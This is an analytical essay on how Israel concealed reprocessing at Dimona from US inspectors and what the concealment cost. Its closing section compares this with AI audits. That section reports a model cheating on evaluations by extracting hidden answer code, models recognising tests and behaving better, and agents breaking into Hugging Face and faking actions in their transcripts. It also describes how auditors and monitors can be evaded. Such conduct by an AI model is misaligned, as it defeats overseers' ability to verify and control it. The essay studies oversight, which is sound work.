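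Those officials agreed that Israel should stop short of building weapons and sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. They disagreed about using the Phantom jets to pressure Israel. David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, wrote on 14 July that failing to apply pressure "would involve us in a conspiracy with Israel". Kissinger wrote in a draft a few days later that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". By then he had told a colleague that Nixon was "leery" of using the jets. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nixon White House opposed Israeli nuclear efforts*, cancelling the sale would have been politically disastrous at home.

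On 29 July, Packard and Elliot Richardson, the acting secretary of state, asked Rabin whether Israel would sign the treaty, promise not to possess nuclear weapons and hold back its missiles. Rabin praised the Dimona visits during this conversation but did not answer the questions. Two months later, Meir came to Washington.

Nixon and Meir met alone on 26 September 1969. Nixon later told Barbour that he had dictated a record, but nobody has found one in either country's archives. Historians have inferred what they agreed from later events. Kissinger wrote that Nixon mainly wanted Israel to make "no visible introduction of nuclear weapons" and carry out no tests. Meir apparently promised this, and Cohen and Burr think she probably also acknowledged, openly or by implication, that Israel could already make the bomb.

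In October, Rabin gave his government's answers to Kissinger and then to Richardson. Israel would "not become a nuclear power", and its next government would consider the treaty. Richardson reported these answers to Nixon in the State Department's *Israel's Nuclear Program* (1969). When Kissinger asked how a country could become a nuclear power without possessing nuclear weapons, Rabin said only that his government preferred its own wording. Kissinger advised Nixon to accept this wording because it gave the administration a written reason for "standing down". In February 1970, Rabin told Kissinger that Israel would not sign the treaty, in light of Nixon's conversation with Meir.

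The White House then decided to end the visits. No published document shows that Meir asked for this, but the visits had little purpose left, because under the new understanding Washington no longer insisted that Israel have no nuclear weapons. Another team might also have found something that officials would have had to act on.

Lower-ranking officials did not know about the decision. In June 1970 Robert Munn, who worked on Israel at the State Department, was still trying to arrange another visit. Melvin Laird, Nixon's defense secretary, recalled that Kissinger had kept the proposal away from the committee of senior officials because he feared they would outvote him.

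### Three explanations for the failure

Cohen and Burr attribute the deception's success mainly to Israeli skill. The Americans were capable scientists who asked sensible questions about fuel, waste and uranium, but the Israelis had weeks to prepare for each one-day visit. The laboratory they showed was real, with its own researchers and a budget dispute, so they had to hide only the way down to the plant and some of the records. The best evidence for this explanation is Eshkol's fear in 1963 that the Americans would discover the plant. He would have had no reason to worry if he had thought Washington already knew or didn't care. Culler's and Kintner's surprise decades later also suggests that the deception had worked on them.

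Deception explains why the teams saw nothing, but not why intelligence agencies with other sources took so long to change their minds. Hersh argues in *The Samson Option* that American officials could have known much more but chose not to. In his account, Washington wanted the visits mainly to reassure Arab governments and Congress, and a team that found the plant would have forced a president to choose between confronting Israel and accepting its bomb. The committee's 1960 report, the photo interpretation that Culler never saw and the fact that Barbour welcomed caution in 1967 all fit this account. So does a 2006 interview with Hughes, from which Cohen and Burr report that some intelligence officials had considered the State Department's reassuring view in late 1967 "politically biased".

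The documents support Hersh's view for 1969 and afterwards. Nixon and his senior officials thought Israel probably had the bomb, and the White House stopped sending people to inspect Dimona. The case is much weaker for the years before that. Kennedy threatened Israel over access to Dimona, and Hughes asked for a prompt inspection because he took the Israeli claims seriously. No public document shows that a senior official knew about the underground plant and kept quiet.

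American officials also kept asking for more than Israel would give. They wanted visits twice a year, two days on site, an answer about the Argentine uranium and, in 1967, smears. When Israel refused, they usually complained and then accepted what it offered. In August 1963, Ball told Kennedy that Eshkol's terms were probably "the most we can hope to get" (Ball 1963, in *JFK & Israel's Nuclear Program*). Since officials kept making requests, they seem to have wanted to know what Israel was doing at Dimona, but they were not willing to quarrel with Israel over it.

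The third explanation is that no team could have succeeded under these conditions. Three visitors with one day, no samples and only their hosts' records would have written much the same report whether or not there was a reprocessing plant beneath them. The 1964 team came close to saying this when it warned that visitors without police powers could not find a well-hidden facility. If this explanation is right, the deception didn't have to be brilliant and could have worked without the reported false control rooms and bricked-up lifts.

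But the terms can't explain why the teams were so confident. The 1967 scientists wrote that there was no reprocessing plant, when they could have written that they had found none and couldn't rule one out. The 1966 team had entered almost every building, so more access of the same kind would not have been enough to find the plant. Smears, purchase records or a tip about the excavation might have revealed it.

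For the years up to 1967, the evidence fits the view that Israel deceived the American scientists competently, under visit terms that made deception easy. The terms stayed weak because successive US administrations would not risk much to improve them. From 1969, deceiving the scientists mattered far less because President Nixon had decided he could accept the weapons program they were supposed to be looking for.

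### What the sealed records could decide

The most useful missing document would be one showing what the intelligence committee relied on in December 1960. If the committee had a French informant or a copy of a contract, American officials once had firm knowledge of the plant and did not follow it up. If the committee only inferred the plant from the size of the reactor, the later estimates were an ordinary mistake. The source of the 250-kilogram figure matters for the same reason.

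The 1967 team's full report might show whether anyone had told the team about Hughes's assessment. If officials kept the assessment from the scientists who were supposed to test it, that would be the best evidence yet that some officials did not want an answer. The 1968 and 1969 reports could show what the Israelis restricted and whether Culler ever mentioned fresh plaster.

The intelligence reports prepared for Kissinger's study, which bear on Nixon's decision, are still secret. In early September 1969 Richard Helms, the CIA director, sent Nixon an envelope marked "to be opened only by: The President". Archivists have the envelope but not its contents. The CIA also still withholds later papers. Ynet's *Declassified documents reveal when US learned Israel was inching toward nuclear bomb* mentions a 1976 document on Dimona that the agency released with every word blacked out.

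Only Israeli records could show how Dimona's staff prepared for the visits, and so how skilled the deception really was.

### Doubts that nobody pressed

American reluctance made the deception easier. Each time Washington let a question drop, Israel no longer had to prepare an answer that would stand up to checking. Eban apparently never said where the Argentine uranium was, so Israel did not have to produce false stores or shipping papers for it. In 1967 de-Shalit refused to let the team take smears, but the team went ahead with its tour and reported favourably, so Israel did not have to keep every surface free of plutonium. In 1969 Meir did not grant the extra visit, and there is no sign that Israel faced any consequences.

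If Johnson or Nixon had made the Phantoms conditional on a second visit in which inspectors took samples, Israel would have had to clean the site and perhaps stop the plant, admit what it was doing, or risk losing the aircraft. Any of these would have hurt Israel. The officials who proposed using the jets to pressure Israel understood this, but Nixon overruled them.

After the visits ended, Dimona's staff no longer had to spend weeks preparing for Americans. Israel still had to avoid testing or announcing a weapon, but now Washington helped keep the secret. In 1975 the State Department refused to tell Congress with certainty that Israel had the bomb, although American intelligence agencies were convinced it did.

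## What the concealment cost

No known published source gives a budget for deceiving the American visitors. Cohen and Burr write that Dimona's staff put in "weeks of efforts" before each visit, but they don't say how many people took part or what it cost. Any estimate has to start from the costs and staff numbers that the American teams recorded and a few Israeli papers of uncertain origin.

This section covers the concealment overhead, meaning the extra money, staff time, lost output and risk that Israel bore because it was hiding reprocessing. It excludes the price of the reprocessing plant itself, since Israel would have had to pay something similar to build one in the open. American specialists estimated in 1964 that a full-sized plant would cost about $20 million.

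### What Dimona cost in total

The 1964 team's figure of $60 million for the site began as a guess by one of the Americans, who suggested 160 to 170 million Israeli pounds, or about $53 to $57 million. The team reported that the Israelis all seemed surprised and that Pratt replied that the cost would be somewhat higher. He said the reactor had gone about 30 per cent over its estimate and the whole site about 20 per cent, which implies an original estimate of about $50 million for the site. His total probably left out the underground plant, since the visitors didn't know it existed.

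Other estimates are higher. Eisenhower's was $100 to $200 million, though it is unclear what he based it on, according to the National Security Archive's *Dimona Revealed*. The National Interest's *The Inside Story of How Israel Built Nuclear Weapons* estimates that Israel probably paid France alone at least $80 to $100 million.

The highest figure for Dimona's cost, $340 million, comes from an undated handwritten note whose writer asks a fellow minister whether they would have voted for the project had they known it would cost that much. Rabinowitz, in *The Secret Handwritten Memos behind Israel's Nuclear Project*, thinks the finance minister, Pinchas Sapir, probably wrote it, and Sapir's daughter has said the handwriting is his. But the historian Adam Raz got the note from an undisclosed source, and Rabinowitz warns that historians have no authoritative way to tell whether it is genuine.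 The editors who put it online as *Undated, unsigned handwritten note, presumably written by Minister Pinchas Sapir* also advise readers to treat it as unauthenticated.

Sputnik News' *Israel Began Nuclear Weapons Program Without Telling Gov't, Knesset, Memos Show* (2019) gives other figures from Raz's papers. It is a weak source, a Russian state agency's summary that attributes the $340 million note to Abba Eban instead of Sapir. It says Peres estimated the reactor's cost at about $53 million in April 1962. In 1964 the cabinet was discussing a figure of $60 million, while the minister Yigal Allon thought the true cost was three times that.

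| Date | Who | Estimate | What it covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1960 | Eisenhower | $100 to $200 million | The project; basis unclear |
| May 1961 | Staebler and Croach | $35 million | The reactor and supporting buildings, at American prices |
| April 1962 | Peres, according to Sputnik News | $53 million | The reactor |
| January 1964 | U.S. inspection team | $60 million | The site as the visitors knew it |
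| 1964 | Allon, according to Sputnik News | $180 million | The reactor; three times the cabinet's figure |
| Undated | Probably Sapir, according to Rabinowitz | $340 million | "Dimona" |
| Later estimate | The National Interest | At least $80 to $100 million | Payments to France only |

If the papers are genuine, Pratt gave the Americans the same figure Israel's own ministers were using, and it may have misled both. The visitor's guess was also very close to Peres's 1962 estimate, which might explain why the Israelis looked surprised.

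Even if Dimona did cost $340 million, the $280 million that the visitors never heard about would have covered more than concealment, including the hidden plant, ordinary overruns and perhaps the work on the bomb itself. Perkovich (2006), in *The Sampson Option*, a review of Michael Karpin's book about the Israeli bomb, writes that Israel's leaders used "Dimona" among themselves to mean building nuclear weapons. The note's figure may likewise refer to the whole program.

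Running costs are better documented. The 1967 team recorded a budget of 31 million pounds, or $10.3 million. According to the report that Brown forwarded, Pratt had wanted the same total, including research, two years earlier. According to the Atomic Energy Commission, half the budget went on salaries for about 1,200 people, an average of about $4,300 a year each.

The overhead of concealment falls into five parts: one-time construction, preparation for each visit, lost or delayed output, secrecy among the program's own people, and diplomatic harm, including the risk of exposure.

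### Building underground

A pit with the dimensions Hersh gave, 80 by 200 feet and 80 feet deep, has a volume of about 36,000 cubic metres. No contract for the digging is public, so the prices used here are assumptions. The work would have cost about $180,000 at $5 a cubic metre, for easy ground, or about $725,000 at $20, to allow for rock. The builders would have needed a wider pit to work in, but even twice the higher figure is about $1.5 million, or 2.4 per cent of the $60 million.

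Building underground adds expenses besides digging. The walls have to hold back the earth, and every piece of equipment has to go down a shaft or in before the roof is on. If all this added 10 to 50 per cent to the price of a $20 million plant, the extra cost was $2 million to $10 million. The percentage range is also an assumption, and is deliberately wide.

Israel probably didn't have to spend much to hide the digging. The National Security Archive describes "vast excavation and construction work" at Dimona that began at least two years before Washington discovered the project. Another pit on a site that large needed no separate explanation, although American photo interpreters did wonder about the amount of excavated earth.

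Israel seems to have buried the reprocessing plant mainly to hide it, though it had other reasons to build underground. Israeli officials feared an Egyptian air attack, and in 1964 they were already planning an underground emergency command post at Dimona's medical centre. Earth also provides cheap shielding against radiation. But if bombing had been the main worry, the used fuel would have needed protection just as urgently. The plant was underground from the start, yet in 1966 the fuel was still in what the Atomic Energy Commission team called an "easily destroyed" canal in the reactor building. No team reported that the Israelis had built extra heavy protection for the fuel and the reactor until 1967. Nobody can say how much of the cost of building underground was due to secrecy.

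The fences and guards mostly shouldn't count as a cost of concealment, because a purely civilian reactor in the same desert would have needed them too. The Israelis electrified one of the fences because of sabotage around their Jordan River water project.

Most of the reported disguises would have been cheap. A few workers could have bricked up a lift shaft in a day or two. The false control room, if it existed, would have cost far more, because it would have needed panels and instruments that behaved like a reactor's.

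### Preparing for the visitors

Cohen and Burr report how long staff spent preparing but not how many took part, so the number of people here is an assumption. If 200 of the 1,200 staff worked on nothing else for four weeks, the preparation took about 15 person-years. The table compares this with a low case, based on the three or four dozen people on site for the 1964 visit, and an upper limit in which the entire staff took part.

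| Assumption | Person-years | Share of the year's staff time | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 people for two weeks | 1.5 | 0.1 per cent | $7,000 |
| 200 people for four weeks | 15 | 1.3 per cent | $66,000 |
| All 1,200 for four weeks | 92 | 7.7 per cent | $396,000 |

In the middle case, pay alone comes to 0.6 per cent of the annual budget. Including each person's share of Dimona's other running costs brings the total to about $130,000, or 1.3 per cent. Pay for the six annual visits from 1964 to 1969 would have come to about $400,000.

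Even 200 people is probably too many, because large-scale preparation would have been hard to explain to employees who were not supposed to know inspectors were coming.

But the work would have fallen on people who were hard to replace. Only about 150 or 160 of Dimona's employees were scientists, engineers or other technical staff. If all of them had spent four weeks a year on the visits, the centre would have lost nearly 8 per cent of its technical work.

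The Israelis also spent time and money on hospitality. In 1964 an army helicopter with a crew of four flew the visitors to Haifa and the Dead Sea. In 1966 the army hurriedly moved in a squad to guard them while they looked at an empty site for a phosphate plant. A country with nothing to hide might have treated its guests the same way, so little of this counts as a cost of concealment.

### Lost plutonium

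Concealment could also have reduced the amount of plutonium the program produced, and lost reactor time was the hardest loss to make up. In May 1965 Hughes told Secretary of State Rusk that each load of fuel would take about nine months to irradiate and cool and would yield about 4 kilograms. There was no way to make the reactor work faster. Delays in separation were much easier to make up, because used fuel could be stored indefinitely and a plant could process a whole load in a few weeks. Hughes believed that Israel had no such plant, but his reasoning also applies to the plant it was hiding.

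Israel could therefore have shut the underground plant for a visit and caught up afterwards. In Vanunu's time the plant worked only 34 weeks a year, so its managers might not have needed an extra shutdown. Turning down the reactor for a day would also have lost little plutonium, since at 26 MW it made only about 25 grams a day.

If the operators swapped unrecorded fuel for declared fuel before each visit, they would have lost more production, because the swap required one more complete fuel change than usual. If reloading the reactor took as long as the seven to ten days needed to empty it, the reactor would have lost two to three weeks of operation. That would have reduced output by about 0.35 to 0.5 kilograms of plutonium, or 4 to 6 per cent of an annual output of 8 kilograms.

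Dividing the site's $10.3 million running costs by those 8 kilograms gives a rough price for the lost plutonium of about $1.3 million a kilogram. At that price, an extra fuel change would have cost about half a million dollars, several times as much as the staff's preparations. The estimate overstates the running cost of producing plutonium because it includes every laboratory and canteen at Dimona, but it also leaves out the cost of building the reactor.

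The reactor's logbook was probably false, because Israel could hardly have had enough plutonium for its first devices if the reactor had run as little as the logbook showed. If so, this part of the deception took little more than the work of keeping the logbook. The loss would have been far greater if the reactor had really run that little.

### Idle plants and real research

The uranium plants that visitors saw idle in 1965 and 1966 had far more capacity than Dimona needed, so the idleness may not have reduced production. Even if Israel was replacing the reactor's whole load twice a year, the fuel plant had only four to six months of work a year. The uranium metal plant, running continuously, could have produced enough metal for two loads in about four months. Israel could therefore have scheduled the visits for weekends when the plants were already idle.

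At most, Israel lost the operators' time. About 70 people were missing from the two plants in January 1965. If Israel kept paying them for a year to do nothing, that cost about $300,000. More likely, some moved to other jobs on the site and some left. The 1966 team also found sand and rust in the metal plant, which suggests real neglect, because managers who had stopped the machinery only for show would probably have kept it in working order.

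The research program may have cost much more than preparing for the visits. In 1965 Pratt requested 5 million Israeli pounds, or about $1.7 million. A year later the Atomic Energy Commission team thought research might take up about $5 million of Dimona's $10 million budget. The team may have mistaken pounds for dollars, but even $1.7 million is about four times the estimated pay for preparing for all six annual visits.

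Whether to count this money as a cost of concealment depends on what Israel would have done without American visitors. The scientists' work made Dimona believable as a civilian centre. But much of it was real research, and some, such as the experiments with plutonium metal, was also useful for weapons. Israel also needed the research to keep good scientists in the desert, as Pratt had warned.

The American embassy's science attaché had suggested that Dimona might be partly a bluff, meant to make Arab governments more cautious. Hughes replied in 1965 that Israel had spent far more than a bluff would justify. It is just as unlikely that Israel ran a large research centre only as cover for a yearly visit by three Americans. It probably paid for the research mostly for other reasons, and the cover added little to the cost.

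### Secrecy among Israelis

Dimona's scientists could publish some of their work but could not say where they had done it. In 1964 the metallurgist Bar Or showed the American visitors papers he was preparing for publication, none of which indicated that the work came from Dimona. Other papers credited only Israel's Atomic Energy Commission. This must have made it harder for the scientists to build a reputation. There is no evidence, though, that secrecy caused the dissent that led to Pratt losing his job.

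Secrecy also limited American funding for research at Dimona. In 1964 Katchalski, the prime minister's scientific adviser, asked the visitors unofficially whether the United States might help pay for research there with counterpart funds, local currency that came from American aid. They replied that joint projects would be easier if Israel opened the site. The next team recommended offering research support on condition that Israel declassified Dimona. By 1966 some American money was reaching Dimona's projects through other Israeli institutes, but nobody recorded how much more an open centre might have received.

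The project's leaders also kept much of its financing out of the ordinary budget. According to The National Interest, Ben-Gurion feared the army would object if he took money from defence, so he set up a private fund. Perkovich reports Karpin's finding that Abraham Feinberg raised about $40 million from some 25 millionaires between 1958 and 1960.

West Germany may have provided much more. The Express Tribune's *Germany 'secretly financed' much of Israel's Dimona nuclear project, report claims*, which summarises an investigation by the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz*, says that the German government secretly lent Israel 140 to 160 million marks a year between 1961 and 1973, nearly 2 billion marks in all. Officials described the money as aid for "Negev development", and their paperwork referred to unnamed developing countries. The German foreign minister reportedly did not know about the loans.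 It is unclear how much of the money reached Dimona, and *Haaretz* considers the project's total cost an open question.

Hidden financing made it easier to spend money without scrutiny. Perkovich writes that Israel's leaders never properly added up the cost of the bomb or seriously debated it. Sapir, the finance minister, apparently wondered afterwards whether his colleagues would have approved the real cost, so he cannot have had much control over it.

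Secrecy may not have caused the roughly $10 million in overruns that Pratt admitted to. The Israelis told the 1964 team that their reactor safety committee was very strict, and that construction might otherwise have been as much as 30 per cent cheaper. Open nuclear projects also often run over budget. But if the $340 million note is accurate, poor scrutiny may have been the effect of secrecy that cost the Israeli treasury the most. Peres and the project's other supporters may have seen the poor scrutiny as an advantage, since an honest estimate might have lost them the vote.

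### The risk of exposure

The secret strained Israel's relations with Washington, though Israel apparently lost no aid over it. The National Security Archive describes the exchange of letters with Kennedy in 1963 as a "near-diplomatic crisis". Two prime ministers and their advisers spent months on Dimona, and Israel had to accept visits that it did not want. Some of this would have happened without the underground plant, because Kennedy would still have worried about a large, secretly built reactor.

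The visits also created dangers for Israel. In 1966 de-Shalit told the Americans that Israelis blamed the leak about the previous year's visit for a speech in which Nasser talked of destroying Israel's nuclear program. The Israelis feared a surprise attack. A new army base stood near Dimona, and the embassy's acting science attaché thought that some of Israel's new Hawk anti-aircraft missiles were in the area. De-Shalit personally believed that open inspection would make Israel safer by reducing suspicion, but his government could not allow it without revealing the reprocessing plant under the site.

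Israel stood to lose the most if the Americans found the plant. De-Shalit also said that his government had long recognised that it could not develop nuclear weapons against the wishes of the American government or of the American Jews whose donations Israel relied on. He meant this as reassurance, but Israel risked losing the support of both if the plant was discovered. By the late 1960s, it also risked losing the Phantom jets.

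Even a small chance of losing foreign funding could outweigh everything Israel spent on the visits. Under the reported German arrangement, for example, Israel was to receive $50 million a year in loans for ten years, and a later agreement in effect turned the loans into a gift. Bonn was afraid that Arab governments would learn of its cooperation with Israel. If exposure of the plant had carried even a one-in-fifty chance (an invented figure) of costing Israel one year's payment, the expected loss would have been $1 million, more than twice the estimated pay for preparing all six annual visits. Nobody knows how Bonn or Washington would have reacted.

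### Small, large and unknown costs

| Part of the overhead | Rough size | What makes it uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed construction | $2 to $10 million, once | Assumed extra cost of building underground; burial also protected the plant from bombs |
| Preparation for each visit | About $66,000 in pay | Assumes 200 people for four weeks |
| Lost or delayed output | From almost nothing to about half a kilogram of plutonium a visit | Nobody has shown that the operators swapped fuel |
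| Secrecy among Israelis | Possibly large | No reliable total cost for Dimona, and no record of who left or what money Israel missed |
| Diplomatic cost and exposure | No known loss of aid; the possible loss was enormous | The Americans never found the plant |

Preparing for the visits was almost certainly cheap. Construction was probably the largest cost that can be estimated, and Israel paid it only once. Even $10 million for burial, plus the pay for six rounds of preparation, comes to about 17 per cent of the $60 million the Americans heard about, or 3 per cent of $340 million. Research would add at least $1.7 million a year if Israel funded it only as cover, which is unlikely.

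The surviving evidence is not enough to estimate the costs of internal secrecy or of possible exposure, and either could have been larger than all the other costs combined.

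## What AI auditors are allowed to see

At Dimona, American scientists could enter almost every building, but they could not take samples or carry away documents. By contrast, outside evaluators of AI companies can usually put thousands of questions to a model, but they seldom see the computers it runs on or learn what other models the company has. How much a company would have to spend to deceive evaluators depends on what access they have.

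*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed evaluations of AI models up to December 2025. Most evaluators had black-box access, meaning they could only send prompts and read the answers, as ordinary users do. A few, mainly government institutes, had also seen internal documents or a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. White-box access, which includes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), was very rare. Most assessments covered one model at one moment and depended on the developer's goodwill.

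### Testing a model through an interface

In June 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). OpenAI gave METR access to the final version and a "railfree" version, which apparently lacked the usual safeguards. OpenAI also shared the model's raw chain of thought and answered a questionnaire.

METR caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. When METR counted cheating attempts as failures, the model could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 11 hours. When METR counted them as successes, the task length rose above 270 hours. An evaluator who saw only the scores could have overestimated that length more than twentyfold.

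OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's evaluation before publication. METR understood that they were checking only for confidential material, and METR did not change any of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

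Models can also recognise a test and behave better than they would in ordinary use. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, argues that evaluators need white-box access to deal with this, because a model's written reasoning may not show that it has recognised the test. Dimona's visitors did not face this problem, because a reactor works the same way during an inspection as at any other time.

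The British government's AI Security Institute also tests models. Its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the institute received "helpful-only" versions of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent that don't refuse harmful requests, along with the safety monitor's chain of thought. The institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities, and OpenAI changed its products and safeguards in response.

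Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible for the UK's AI testing institute, told the journalist Sandle in about August 2026 that the institute had pre-release access to almost every leading Western model. On 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute that access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that similar American organisations did get it. Britain could not legally require access because it has not made pre-release testing mandatory, as eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* explains.

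### Working inside the companies

Some evaluators have examined more than a product that is about to be released. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but each could redact its own information or leave the project at any point without the public finding out. METR acknowledged leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment, partly to keep good relations with the companies.

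Evaluators can also review a company's written reasoning. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research, using some unpublished Anthropic documents. A review like this can find a weak argument, but the company still supplies most of the facts.

The closest recent equivalent of a Dimona visit was at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of their visit.

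The investigators were originally meant to have two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request. OpenAI also chose the period investigated, which ended on 13 July and so left out the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. They also could not search OpenAI's infrastructure directly and had to ask for the data they wanted.

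At first they worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit they received an overlapping set of 1,196, covering agents that had used a message board to coordinate the attack. In a check rather like a material balance, they picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From the results they estimated that they had transcripts for the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board.

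This was better evidence than a single set of internally consistent records, although OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts. The agents could also introduce false information, whereas at Dimona only people could have falsified the logbook. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained actions that agents had faked, apparently all on a small scale.

OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report. The investigators stated at the top that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. This assurance covered only information the investigators had seen.

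Auditors still have little access to training records. The OpenAI investigation did not cover how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents and run every model involved.

Companies have good reasons to limit access. Weights are valuable and easy to copy, and letting outsiders handle them creates new opportunities for theft. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, held workshops on this problem and produced a matrix of access types and their risks. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing solutions from other industries, such as having auditors work on company premises with monitored computers. Anthropic and the UK institute have also tried secure hardware that protects both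 the model and the evaluator's tests, but only with small systems not in commercial use.

### The Llama 4 that people could not download

In April 2025, the version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that evaluators had tested turned out to differ from the version Meta had released. The evaluators were ordinary users of LMArena, a website that ranks models by having people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. When Meta released Maverick, it advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", in an announcement that Willison quotes.

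Meta disclosed that the version of Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena was experimental, and the entry was named "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". But heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that nothing on LMArena indicated that the score did not apply to the freely available model.

In response to users' questions, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, with the prompts, answers and votes. *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that the experimental version consistently gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters.

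Meta told The Verge that it experimented with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. LMArena's rules had not specifically forbidden customised versions. LMArena then changed its rules and tested the downloadable version. That version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AiNews.

People credited the score to the wrong model even though the entry was labeled accurately. Meta had published the weights of the released version, so anyone could compare it with the ranked one, but users of a closed model see only what the company's interface gives them. These events don't prove that Meta meant to deceive anyone, and a popularity ranking is not a safety audit.

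For closed models, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to develop statistical signatures, patterns in a model's answers that would show whether the public is using the model the auditors tested. The auditors would have to keep checking, because a company can alter a model's instructions, filters or tools without changing the model itself. A matching signature also wouldn't reveal anything about other models that the company uses internally. Auditors can be right about the flagship product and miss a riskier system elsewhere, much as the Dimona teams were right about the pilot plant but missed the hidden reprocessing.

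### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act gives officials a right to examine models. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the act's rules for general-purpose models. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can request documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation and require a company to reduce risks. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

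The act allows access through an interface or other technical means, including to source code. The Commission can fine a company that refuses access or supplies misleading information, whereas Israel is not known to have been penalised for doing either. But the Commission's powers under the act do not include searching a company's offices or data centres without warning.

Companies can show that they comply with the act by signing the accompanying voluntary code of practice or in another way. For models that pose systemic risks, the code calls for independent outside evaluations. It makes exceptions if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company has searched for a qualified evaluator without finding one.

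On 24 August the AI Office sent companies its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risks. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that it has also set up a whistleblower channel. The office may have too few staff to do much more soon. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit's staff at 36. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

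Legal powers are also of little use if officials don't know that an incident has happened. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. The Chinese business news outlet Yicai reported his complaint in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

American state laws rely on disclosure. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, was the first state law to require standard safety disclosures from developers of the most advanced models, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it does not require companies to give auditors access. The state's attorney general enforces the law,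 with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish and follow safety frameworks. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* adds that all developers of frontier models will have to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents to the state's Department of Financial Services.

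A new office in that department will administer the law and can make rules under it. The attorney general can seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original version, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

Under both state laws, a false statement could be costly if someone discovered it, but outsiders would still need another way to find out it was false.

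### Four levels of audit

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance and state what auditors at each level could still miss.

| Level | Time | What auditors would see | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an interface; some internal documents | Any intentional concealment |
| 2 | At least months | Samples of training logs; records of computing use and safety decisions; staff from several departments | Undisclosed training runs; long-running concealment |
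| 3 | Several years | The weights of all models; training data; detailed logs; internal messages about safety | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Continuous | All of this, with tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections of facilities | Completely new ways of evading checks |

They estimate very roughly that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they thought that no one had gone beyond level 1 and that level 4 was not yet feasible. The investigation at OpenAI had some features of level 2, such as staff interviews and internal records, but it lasted six days and covered a single incident.

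By this scale, the Dimona visits were probably closest to level 1, since the Americans took most of what Israel told them on trust.

### Checking an international agreement

Governments that agreed to limit AI training would need to know about undeclared computers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that level 4 audits may eventually be necessary to verify cooperation between the United States and China. The main tool for these audits would be compute accounting, which means tracking how a company uses its computing power. This resembles the uranium balance at Dimona, except that auditors would count hours of chip time instead of tonnes of metal.

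An inventory of chips would give inspectors the total computing time to account for. A site with 10,000 chips, for instance, has 87.6 million chip-hours available in a year. If its owner declared 30 million for training and 45 million for serving customers, inspectors would ask about the other 12.6 million. Some of that would be idle time and repairs, which the Israelis also claimed for their reactor.

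But an inventory could miss chips that nobody listed, just as the 1966 balance missed the Argentine uranium. Inspectors would therefore want to compare the inventory with manufacturers' sales records and count the chips on site.

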